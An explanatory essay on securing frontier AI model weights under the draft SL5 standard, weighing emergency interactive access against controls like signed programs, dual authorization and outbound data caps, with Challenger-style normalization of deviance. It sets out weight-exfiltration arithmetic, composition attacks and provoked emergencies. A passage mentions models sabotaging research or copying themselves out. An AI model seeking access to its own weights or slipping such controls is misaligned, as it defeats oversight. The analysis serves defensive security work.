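# Emergency Interactive Access to Protected AI Model Weights and the Erosion of Security Exceptions

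## Protected weights and the ban on interactive code

Emergency interactive access to AI model weights lets a researcher run newly written code directly on a protected model for a short time and a stated purpose. Normally, a security rule allows only programs that the organisation has tested and signed in advance. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well. In a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, they fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

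Model weights attract thieves because a stolen copy provides the model without most of the cost of developing it. The American research organisation RAND, in its study *Securing AI Model Weights*, described the weights as the place where all the expensive inputs to a model end up: computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. A thief avoids nearly all of this spending, but still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and hardware to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The stolen copy also runs without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.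 The theft is permanent, too. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

States have a further motive to steal model weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating AI research inside the laboratory rather than from sales to customers. If they are right, a government that steals such a model gains the capacity to do research more than a product to sell.

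### Security Level 5

RAND's study also supplied the scale people now use to measure these defences. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. Even the middle level is demanding, since RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for stopping organised cybercrime and insiders and allows six to twelve months to put them in place.

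SL5, the top level, assumes a much more capable attacker. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and spend years on the task, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation can also use infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades.

No leading developer appears to be near that. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, but it relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic's own account is better evidence. The company conceded in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The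 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

The ban on interactive code comes from version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. The draft is a proposal and binds no laboratory. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit, cross-industry project, not a regulator. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project's mission as creating the option of SL5 for American laboratories. The draft's acknowledgements list security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a notice that a listing does not necessarily mean endorsement.

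The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to, and one of its primary use cases is a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research. In that case, the ban would take effect quickly for researchers who had worked without it for years, at about the time when losing a week of work would seem most harmful.

### Eager execution and compiled graphs

Much AI research code runs eagerly, meaning the computer carries out each operation as soon as the code issues it. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model handles a certain kind of prompt oddly at its twentieth layer. (Layers are the successive stages that process a model's input, and activations are the intermediate numbers each stage produces.) In an eager session, she runs one prompt through the first twenty layers, prints the average activation, and sees that it is ten times the usual value.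 She types a second line to find which word causes the spike, then a third that sets the abnormal activation to zero and lets the model finish its answer. All this may take five minutes, and she could not have written the third line at the start because it depended on the results of the first two.

With a compiled graph, a researcher has to describe the entire computation beforehand, such as running 500 prompts through twenty layers, averaging the activations for each prompt and returning the averages. A compiler turns that description into a fixed set of operations, which a reviewer can inspect, test and sign before it runs on the weights. The reviewer can also calculate how much data it will return. If the layer is 8,192 numbers wide and each number takes two bytes, the full activations for a single token come to about 16 kilobytes, while an average takes two bytes. But if one of the averages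 looks strange, the researcher needs another graph to investigate it, and the reviewer has to test and sign that one too. She can save a round by guessing her follow-up questions and building them into the first graph, but this makes the output larger and the review longer.

A fixed program is a tolerable constraint for a finished model that only answers queries. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities with fixed software and one-way data links, and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology. Research is harder to do under this constraint because the program keeps changing.

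These terms map only loosely onto the draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit "interactive coding environments" but mention neither eager execution nor compiled graphs. A tested and signed script could run its operations eagerly and still comply, because nobody changes it while it runs. The ban prevents a person from deciding what to run next during a session, and a compiled graph is a convenient alternative to live commands because it can be tested and signed in advance. "Eager access" therefore means permission to run eager, *interactive* code directly on protected weights.

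### Developing on a proxy

The draft does leave researchers somewhere to experiment. It describes the SL5 Network, which has no outside connections and contains one or more Weight Enclaves. These isolated segments hold the systems with direct access to the protected weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) take place inside an enclave when they use a protected model. Lower-risk models and rapid prototyping stay outside the enclaves. In the wider SL5 Network, people and AI systems may run code that has not passed full human review, provided it runs in a confined environment with limited privileges.

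This layout implies a workflow that the draft does not spell out. The researcher writes and debugs her code on a proxy model, a smaller or less sensitive one, where she can work as interactively as she likes. When the code works, she turns it into a fixed program. Reviewers test the program against the standard's threat model and sign it. It then enters the enclave, where the chips check the signature and the program runs on the protected weights. A reduced set of results leaves the enclave.

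RAND's study gives some reason to think this could cover most needs, since it found that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. The difficult cases are those where the proxy and the protected model behave differently, and most requests for eager access would come from them.

### The four controls that eager access would touch

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reprinting each control under its original number and adding guidance for SL5. Eager access would breach one of these controls outright, very probably breach another, and make two more harder to uphold.

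Interactive access breaches CM-7(5) outright. This control allows an enclave to run only programs on an approved list, and a program is added only after testing and cryptographic signing. In an interactive session, code runs seconds after the researcher writes it, which leaves no time for testing or signing.

SI-7(15) requires the AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing, to verify a signature on all code they execute, including operator binaries, which are small routines for single steps such as multiplying two matrices. In an eager session, the researcher's commands mostly call standard routines, each of which could carry a valid signature. But the draft's guidance goes further because of what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which a compromised host computer runs individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data. They suggest two defences.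 Firmware on the chip could check that operations arrive in an approved sequence, or the organisation could allow only fused kernels, larger routines that bundle many operations and have been verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. The first defence requires a sequence known in advance, but the sequence in an eager session isn't known until the session ends. The second might permit some live choice among a small set of verified kernels, but probably not the improvised probing that researchers would be asking for.

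Neither defence is ready. According to the draft, current chips lack mechanisms against composition attacks, and an appendix lists as an open question whether such mechanisms are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Until someone answers that question, a laboratory that lifted the ban could not rely on the hardware to stop a malicious sequence of approved steps.

AC-3(2) requires dual authorization, meaning two authorized people must approve an action before it happens. For operations on weights, at least one of them must be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of the draft's five tiers of staff vetting. The organisation decides which commands need both approvals. Two people can meaningfully approve a signed program because they can read it first. When they approve a four-hour interactive session, the commands do not exist yet, so they are approving only a person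 and a time slot. They could instead both approve each command as it comes, which fully meets the control but gives up much of the speed that made the session attractive.

The last of the four controls, SC-7(10), physically limits how much data can leave an enclave per unit of time. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. It would also keep working during an eager session, which makes it the most reassuring of the four. However, it assumes that the model is far larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave. The draft advises laboratories to protect that assumption by processing results inside the enclave, for instance by aggregating them, but a researcher investigating an unexplained fault tends to want the raw numbers. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a figure for the limit, and how much it protects will depend on that figure, the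 size of the model and the length of the session.

### No procedure for suspending the ban

Version 0.1 contains no procedure for suspending the ban on interactive code. It gives nobody the power to lift the ban, sets no time limit on a suspension and requires no review afterwards. The closest it has to an emergency provision is a NIST remark reprinted under AC-3(2). The remark advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response, which does not cover a training run that is behind schedule.

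The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, and leaves most other controls to later versions. An emergency procedure is mostly paperwork and software, so its absence is only weak evidence that the drafters want the ban to be absolute.

A later revision exists, but nothing visible in it fills the gap. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives an update date of June 4, 2026 and keeps the version number at 0.1. This is a web copy hosted away from the Task Force's official address, so it deserves some caution. In the same copy, *Prevent Exfiltration*, the page for SC-7(10), repeats the March guidance word for word, and *Open Questions* again lists staff vetting, the detection of adversarial data and links between enclaves. The June edit may still have changed CM-7(5), but the unchanged version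 number makes a new emergency regime there unlikely.

### What counts as an exception

An *exception* is an approved departure from a rule that stays in force for everyone else. For example, a laboratory grants an exception if it lets one team run interactive code in the enclave until Friday while every other team still needs signed programs. The NIST wording of CM-7(5) can be confusing because it uses the phrase "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy" for a rule that permits programs on an approved list. Adding a tested and signed program to that list follows the rule, so it is not an exception as defined here.

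*Break-glass access*, named after fire alarms kept behind glass, is an exception that the organisation prepares before any emergency by deciding who may invoke it, on what grounds and with which account. Invoking it then takes minutes, and the organisation reviews each use afterwards. An exception that a manager improvises during an emergency is not break-glass access.

A *compensating control* is a substitute safeguard that an organisation accepts in place of the one a rule requires. It is often a condition of an exception. For example, a team may be allowed to work interactively only if a second engineer watches every command and the outbound link stays closed until the session ends. The draft calls for compensating controls when staff receive provisional access before their vetting is complete, and for similar mitigations where there are too few suppliers, but it includes nothing comparable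 for interactive code.

A laboratory can also *change the rule* by rewriting its version of CM-7(5) so that custodians may always use interactive tools. Custodians then need no permission, and nobody records their use of the tools as a departure from the rule. But if a laboratory approves an exception every week for a year, its researchers in practice follow a different rule from the written one, perhaps without anyone having decided to adopt it.

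### The problem of evidence

It is hard to establish directly whether that would happen at an AI laboratory, because there is no known public record of a laboratory receiving, granting or refusing a request for eager access to weights under a ban like the one in CM-7(5). This is unsurprising, since the standard is a draft, the leading developers are well below SL5 by their own account or by press reports, and a company that granted such an exception would have good security reasons not to disclose it.

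The available evidence therefore comes from other settings, and each analogy's fit has to be judged. Operators of classified computer systems face the same kind of adversary, but their work rarely involves writing and running new code on what they protect. Hospitals have used emergency access to patient records for years and have logs to study, but a doctor locked out of a record may lose a patient within the hour, and no attacker is spending a billion dollars to break into a hospital ward's computer. The AI developers' own disclosures cover the relevant people and deadlines, but under security rules much weaker than SL5. A finding applies best where the rule slows its users down every day, where pressure to relax it peaks at deadlines, and where a harmful exception can't be distinguished from a harmless one for months. The last condition matters most for weights, because a successful theft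 may leave no trace, and a laboratory could keep counting sessions as safe only because it had detected nothing.

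## Why researchers ask for direct access and what a session exposes

No request for eager access is public, but several developers have published accounts of what went wrong while they trained large models and how their engineers responded. These accounts give a rough idea of how often engineers would need a live session. They are biased, however, because most of these developers also release their weights, so they had no reason to restrict their own engineers' access or to record whether a check needed a live session or could have waited for a signed program.

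### How often training runs stop

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and engineers track its progress through the loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall over time. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe two months of training OPT-175B, an older Meta language model with 175 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on 992 graphics processors. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by their estimate, more than 70 automatic ones, or about one interruption every 14 hours. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find and remove the faulty ones, and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the rest of the training state.

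Later runs had the same trouble. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that hardware problems came up almost every week while a 65-billion-parameter model was being trained on 480 processors, and that a single failed processor forced the developers to restart the whole job. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the training software of the time could not recover by itself, so developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand and often took turns on call to finish on time.

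But hardware failures give engineers little reason to ask for eager access. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes training runs on up to 4,096 processors, where most hardware failures came from faulty chips with corrupted memory. These faults did not always raise an error code. The Falcon team caught them by running large matrix multiplications at start-up and by watching for invalid numbers in the traffic between machines. A laboratory could sign both checks once and use them for years, and the start-up test doesn't need the weights. So the count of interruptions overstates the demand for eager access, probably by a lot.

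A better reason to ask for direct access is a run whose loss suddenly rises and stays high. When this happened to OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They noticed that the loss tended to rise sharply when the scaling factor that keeps small values from rounding to zero collapsed and the activations in the last layer grew sharply. After that, they picked restart points where the scaling factor was still healthy and the activations shrank afterwards. They also tried a simpler optimizer, the algorithm that computes each step, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run only sometimes. Upgrading the training library helped.

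Very little of this improvising required a live session. The engineers mostly read a few summary numbers, changed a setting and restarted the run. A signed program that accepts the learning rate as an input could have done the same. The library upgrade would have been harder to handle without a session, because reviewers would have had to test a large body of new code while the run was paused.

### Whether a small model shows the same fault

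The case for eager access is strongest when a fault appears only at full scale, but the evidence that this happens is mixed.

The best-known candidate is runaway attention scores. A language model uses attention to decide how much each word should draw on the others. For each pair of words, it multiplies a "query" vector by a "key" vector to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares. Scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 73% and 27%. If the scores grow a hundredfold, to 200 and 100, the first word gets almost the entire share, and scores that large can cause spikes in the loss. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists this among the challenges of training trillion-parameter models, where the scores can grow without limit. Other kinds of models can have the same problem. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that loss spikes in a self-driving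 model were stopped with QK-Clip, a remedy inspired by the language model Kimi K2.

Chemistry models provide clearer evidence of a threshold. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes sudden jumps in the loss from which a model did not recover by itself. The jumps never occurred in models with fewer than ten layers and seemed more likely in deeper models, so an eight-layer proxy would not have shown them. The researchers found the cause by analysing the model's weight matrices, which requires the kind of access that a Weight Enclave restricts. Still, a proxy somewhat deeper than ten layers might have been enough, and it would have been much smaller than OPT-175B, which has 96 layers.

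Other experiments support using a small proxy model. *MSign* (2026) trained four models with between 5 million and 3 billion parameters, and all four learned smoothly at first and then collapsed in the same way. The largest failed around step 3,000 and the smallest around step 30,000, so a tiny proxy can show this fault if it is trained for long enough. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), settings tuned on a small model remained stable as depth increased from 8 layers to 20, and the deeper models had fewer abnormal activations, though 20 layers is still far from frontier scale. Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of a training dataset partly because those parts tended to destabilise training in a small model, at 1.3 billion parameters.

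The Chinese developer DeepSeek had a harder time at the trillion-parameter scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped loss spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers traced the spikes to abnormally large values in the layers that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. A smaller model might or might not have developed the same values.

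Some faults have no visible symptom to reproduce. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), by the developers of a 120-billion-parameter model, warns that the dangerous failures usually don't crash a run. They leave a plausible loss or checkpoint while breaking something the run depends on. This is probably the best technical argument for letting an engineer look around freely, since nobody can sign a test for a fault nobody has thought of. Good proxies would catch many faults, but a laboratory can't know in advance which ones they will miss.

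### Engineers with a failing run

Once engineers understand a fault, they tend to write a fixed program that checks for it and corrects it. QK-Clip is an example. After each training step, it checks the largest attention score in each attention head (one of the units that compute attention in parallel). If the score exceeds a threshold, it shrinks the weights that produced it. With a largest score of 4,000 and a threshold of 1,000, halving both the query weights and the key weights brings the score down to 1,000. The check takes little enough compute to run all the time. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a training system that collects the largest scores for every layer and passes them to the optimizer, which makes the correction immediately. A reviewer could easily approve such a program. For a model with 100 layers of 100 heads, it reads out 10,000 numbers per step, about 20 kilobytes at two bytes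 each, and none of them has to leave the enclave.

Developers have automated other responses too. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a mechanism that engineers built after recurring spikes. It detects a spike, rolls the run back a short way and temporarily switches on a protective mode. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which covers a much smaller model, describes a rule that skipped five training steps whenever the proposed correction to the weights exceeded a fixed size. The rule took effect twice in the whole run. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that a team with detailed diagnostics built into its training system had only one isolated loss spike during training.

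A signed program can still be wrong for the model it runs on. Kimi K2's developers used a threshold of 100 for attention scores. But *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model before any further training, and the scores barely grew during that training. A check with the wrong threshold would shrink weights that were doing no harm. Reviewers can deal with this by signing a program that accepts any threshold within stated bounds.

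The remaining case for direct access is the first diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault, where an engineer needs each answer to choose the next question. Suppose the diagnosis takes ten questions and reviewers need six hours to test and sign each graph. The engineer then waits two and a half days for a diagnosis she might have finished in an afternoon with direct access. Leaving 10,000 processors idle for that long would cost $1.2 million at an assumed $2 per processor-hour, and leaving 100,000 idle would cost $12 million. Engineers can avoid the idle time by rolling the run back and continuing cautiously while they study a saved checkpoint, as long as the fault doesn't return after the rollback.

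Faults may also occur late in training. In one developer's earlier model, the vast majority of loss spikes came in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that only 52% did in a later model with 32 billion parameters. A spike near the end of a run puts more finished work at risk and leaves less time before a planned release, so engineers would press hardest for a live session then.

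### Interpretability researchers

Interpretability researchers probably need live access more than engineers do, because their work consists largely of follow-up questions, but they are less often in a hurry. A laboratory could cover most routine measurements by signing a set of adjustable probes that let researchers choose the prompt, the layer and the statistic to return. These probes would not cover a new way of altering the model's activations that a researcher thinks of halfway through an experiment.

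She can develop the new method on a proxy model. The protected model's internals may differ from the proxy's, so she can then repeat the measurement in the enclave with a signed program. Exploring behaviour that only the protected model shows is the slow part.

Such exploration can usually wait a few weeks. It becomes urgent when the company is holding a release until it knows, for example, whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or when engineers ask for her help with a failing run. Either way, someone else's project sets the deadline, and the argument for an exception depends on how firm that deadline is.

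### Safety evaluators before a release

Safety evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and undesirable behaviour, often shortly before its planned release. Some work for the developer and some for outside organisations. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops on how outside evaluators could get access safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on these workshops and on consultations, which together involved 39 experts, and uses a scale of three access levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds partial information, such as the model's probabilities for possible next words, and sometimes permission to fine-tune. White-box access includes the weights, the activations and the training data.

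In RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel and colleagues argue that developers currently restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without what they need for effective tests. They think white-box access probably gives the most accurate assessment of risk, whereas black-box tests can mislead evaluators about why a model answered as it did. They want protections that match the threats in each kind of evaluation instead of a blanket restriction. The report's web page is blunter, recommending that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

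Researchers have a good reason to ask for direct access. If a developer turns an evaluator away and releases the model anyway, it understands that model less well, and a rule meant to prevent harm may cause some. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also supports such access, since its signatories promise independent evaluators sufficient access and time, including access to a model's internal components where appropriate.

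But the argument doesn't stretch as far as eager access. RUSI's page asks for evaluation without "unnecessary barriers", which leaves open whether testing and signing the evaluator's code is a necessary one. Hurel and colleagues also rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for both theft and accidental exposure, and they consider write access the riskiest type of all. (These ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative, and Google supported the project.)

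Most evaluations would not need an exception, because talking to the model does not require running code interactively. A signed inference program can accept any prompt, so an evaluator could question the model for weeks without breaching CM-7(5). Fine-tuning can also use a fixed program, with the evaluator supplying only the data. Tests that search the model's internals are harder to run without an exception. Evaluators would have to submit their test programs early and try them on an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

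The developer's reviewers would read an outside evaluator's test before it ran, which makes the test less independent. They could delay it or, in principle, prepare the model for it. An independent reviewer would address this better than an eager session, which the developer would also have to approve. If time runs out, the developer can postpone the release.

### AI agents doing research

Thiergart and colleagues expect protected models to design research experiments and run them in the confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. They also suggest that a protected model could write high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. An agent would therefore have no routine reason to run code on protected weights, though it might still ask to if a laboratory put it in charge of a failing run.

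An agent can work with signed programs more easily than a person can. While a human engineer writes one diagnostic, an agent can write fifty variants, which would answer many of the follow-up questions in advance. But people have to review all of these programs. If 100 agents each submit ten programs a day and each program takes half an hour to review, the laboratory needs about 63 full-time reviewers. The main pressure from agents would then be to let software approve the programs, and a laboratory could give in to it without ever opening an eager session.

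An agent's case for a session would be the weakest of all. The draft counts models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct insider threat, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions. An agent running on the protected model would be asking for unrestricted access to its own weights. Approvers would have to rely on the agent's account of why it needed them, at least when the fault was too obscure to check in time.

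### What an eager session changes

The trusted code base is all the software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. When an enclave runs only signed programs, a laboratory can keep this set small and test every part of it. An eager session adds the researcher's commands, the notebook or terminal she types them in, her debugging tools and every package those tools load. Outsiders wrote most of these packages, and probably nobody at the laboratory has read them in full. A single compromised package can leak the weights even if the researcher is entirely loyal.

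Hurel and colleagues describe a theft of this kind from ordinary business software. In August 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data. An air-gapped enclave would have blocked that route, but an eager session would also contain a trusted add-on like the one the attackers started from.

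A session also changes what leaves the enclave, because the researcher chooses her outputs as she works. Her legitimate results can be large. The raw activations of a single layer take up about 16 kilobytes per token, so 500 prompts of 1,000 tokens produce about 8 gigabytes. Because activations and weights are both long streams of numbers, someone watching the traffic could not easily tell which was leaving.

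Copies may remain after the session ends. When a program crashes, the computer may write the contents of its memory to a file. Notebooks save the results they display, and logs can record values along with commands. The SL5 draft calls for protected data to be readable only inside the accelerator and encrypted again before the host computer can see it. Debugging conflicts with this because its purpose is to display readable values on a screen. Engineers also have a reason to save more than usual during a crisis. *Reversible Foundations* had to reconstruct some of its failures from session records because nobody had saved the relevant files to permanent storage.

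A copy of the weights that leaves the owner's control is hard to recover. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the complete model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite this as their example of accidental exposure. They treat permissions that outlast their authorised period as a separate risk, which would apply to a session account that nobody closes.

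An interactive session threatens the integrity of the weights as well as their secrecy, because an engineer who repairs a training run has to change them. Malicious code in her session could plant a hidden behaviour that later checkpoints would inherit. A limit on outbound data would not prevent this, because the attacker would not need to move any data out of the enclave.

### How much data a session could carry

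The outbound limit would still apply during a session. The draft sets no figure for it, so this example assumes a cap of 1 megabyte per second and a model of one trillion parameters at one byte each, or 1 terabyte. Copying the model at that rate would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. An eight-hour session could transfer 28.8 gigabytes, about 2.9% of the model, so 35 sessions could transfer all of it.

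| Outbound cap | Time to copy 1 TB | Carried in one eight-hour session | Sessions needed for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MB/s | 116 days | 2.88 GB (0.3%) | 348 |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 28.8 GB (2.9%) | 35 |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 288 GB (29%) | 4 |

These figures assume that the thief uses the channel's full capacity and does not compress the weights. The first assumption overstates the danger, since legitimate results need some of that capacity. However, a thief who compressed the weights would need fewer sessions. Many models still work tolerably at half a byte per parameter, and at that size 18 sessions would be enough under the 1 MB/s cap. During training, the weights change at every step, so pieces taken weeks apart would not fit together exactly, but a finished model doesn't have this protection. In either case, the data would only reach the wider SL5 Network, and the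 thief would still have to get it out of there.

A session lets code that nobody has checked send output through the channel, and the cap may then be the only thing slowing a theft down. The channel is open around the clock, but at other times it carries only the output of programs that reviewers have checked, so a thief would have to subvert one of them.

Thirty-five sessions amount to one a week for eight months, or one every working day for seven weeks. Each would expose at most 2.9% of a model, which is of little use to a thief by itself, so the person deciding could reasonably approve every session. The laboratory therefore has to keep one running total of data per model across all sessions and teams. If several enclaves hold the same model, the total has to include all of them, because each has its own outbound link. With five enclaves, a thief would need only seven sessions in each.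 Thiergart and colleagues mention bandwidth accounting as an additional measure, but they don't specify a period to count over or a total at which the laboratory should stop.

### Provoked emergencies

If an adversary knows that engineers get a live session when a training run fails, they have a reason to make a run fail. This is an argument from incentives, not a documented case. Suppose an attacker has compromised a debugging tool that the laboratory's engineers like to use. While the ban on live sessions holds, the tool never reaches the weights. But if the attacker can also disrupt the training run, the engineers may ask for a live session and bring the tool into the enclave themselves.

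Disrupting a training run is probably easier than stealing a model, because the attacker doesn't have to get the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues expect attackers to plant harmful material in training data, and they admit that the best available defences are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. Even ordinary data can make training unstable, as the OPT-175B engineers found when they tested parts of their dataset on a small model.

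The engineers might not recognise a fault as sabotage. The OPT-175B team estimated that it dealt with more than a hundred hardware interruptions in two months, and one more would hardly have stood out. But if faults are that common, an attacker may not need to cause one. If a laboratory opens a session for every serious fault, the attacker can wait for the next one. Causing an emergency is useful mainly when the laboratory rarely opens sessions, so a strict laboratory has more reason than a lax one to check for sabotage before it lets unreviewed code into the enclave.

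## Theories of how exceptions become routine

If at most 2.9% of a model can be extracted in an eight-hour session, the danger to the weights depends mostly on how many sessions a laboratory allows after the first. Three theories suggest why that number might grow. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a group reinterprets its own warning signs. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety scientist, described how cost and workload change working habits. Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham asked how much inconvenience employees will tolerate for security. None of this work concerns AI laboratories, and the theories differ on who would weaken a ban on interactive code and what might stop them.

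### Vaughan and the Shuttle waivers

Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* in her study of the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger disaster, which killed all seven people on board. Her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, describes it as a cultural drift in which people slowly reclassify circumstances from "not okay" to "okay". At NASA, people came to accept damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets.

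According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a seal eroded by 0.053 inches. After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a seal would still hold with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA recorded that the problem need not hold up future launches. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the main seal had lost 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed, while the backup seal had eroded but held.

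Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July with a launch constraint, a formal entry that should have held up flights until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for every flight. The Rogers Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last launch, which matches the six flights between July 29, 1985 and January 12, 1986. Five of the six came back with signs of heat or hot gas at the seals, and all six landed safely.

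Mulloy testified that he had also waived the constraint for Challenger, the seventh flight, but the Commission found no record of that waiver. Staff had marked the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy called an error. Thiokol had asked NASA to close it in December, while its engineers were still looking for a solution. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

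The procedure made waivers easy to repeat. Mulloy could both impose the constraint and waive it. As he understood it, he had to show before each flight that the latest damage was within NASA's experience in earlier flights and tests, so each damaged seal recovered after a flight widened the range of damage he could accept next time. His superiors did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the Rogers Commission found that no system required all levels of management to consider them.

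One of the conditions for continuing to fly the Shuttle probably made the damage worse. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the Shuttle was safe as long as technicians tested every joint for leaks at 200 pounds per square inch. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the seals, and hot gas came through them. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds, the share of flights with nozzle seal problems rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. A compensating control for an eager session could backfire similarly. For example, if a laboratory records every value in a session for later auditing, it also creates another copy of sensitive data that someone could steal.

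Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she at first saw the disaster as a case of misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives, she found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her conclusion that attention to rule violations obscured how engineers and managers had together come to see the damage as normal. In ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), she says that a belief in acceptable risk formed in everyday work and that a "culture of production" in the wider organisation reinforced it.

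If Vaughan is right, a laboratory could follow its exception procedure perfectly and emergency access could still become routine. Early requests would include a full risk analysis, and later ones would refer back to it. This happened at NASA, where an 18-page briefing on the seals in February 1985 named low temperature as a risk, but the one-page version for the top-level review omitted it. Approvers would gradually come to judge a session by whether it resembled previous ones instead of whether it was safe.

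The main objection to this account is hindsight bias. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the Marshall center history *Power to Explore*, argues that the 1986 investigations "tended to read history backwards" and ignored the good test results. It argues that Marshall's engineers had studied the joints carefully and concluded that they were not hazardous. The chapter relies partly on the recollections of managers with reputations to defend, but the objection has merit because anyone who knows the outcome will notice the warnings more than the successful tests.

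This objection has little force against the waivers, because Marshall wrote the constraint six months before the accident. It is less certain what the waivers prove, because the constraint covered the nozzle joint, whereas the gas that destroyed Challenger escaped through a joint between two segments of the rocket. Enforcing the constraint would probably have kept Challenger on the ground, but Mulloy's waivers did not cover the exact fault that killed the crew.

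Vaughan also chose her case because she was looking for an organisation that had broken its rules, and she calls the study retrospective. It can't show how often repeated waivers end in disaster, since nobody investigates the organisations where nothing went wrong. The loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003 looks like a second case, and the official report's findings resembled those on Challenger, but the report is not an independent test of her theory because the investigators had asked Vaughan to join their board.

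### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains the erosion of safeguards without relying on how people interpret warning signs. He observes that any job leaves workers some freedom in how to do it, within three limits: the organisation must not go bankrupt, the workload must stay bearable, and the work must not get out of control. People constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Workers keep the variations that save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. Both pressures push the work away from bankruptcy and overload, and therefore towards the third limit, where accidents happen.

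Safety campaigns counteract this pressure, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while they continue. He also warns that adding a safety margin may not help much, because people adapt and use it up. For instance, if a laboratory halved the outbound data cap on its enclave, approvers might feel comfortable granting twice as many sessions.

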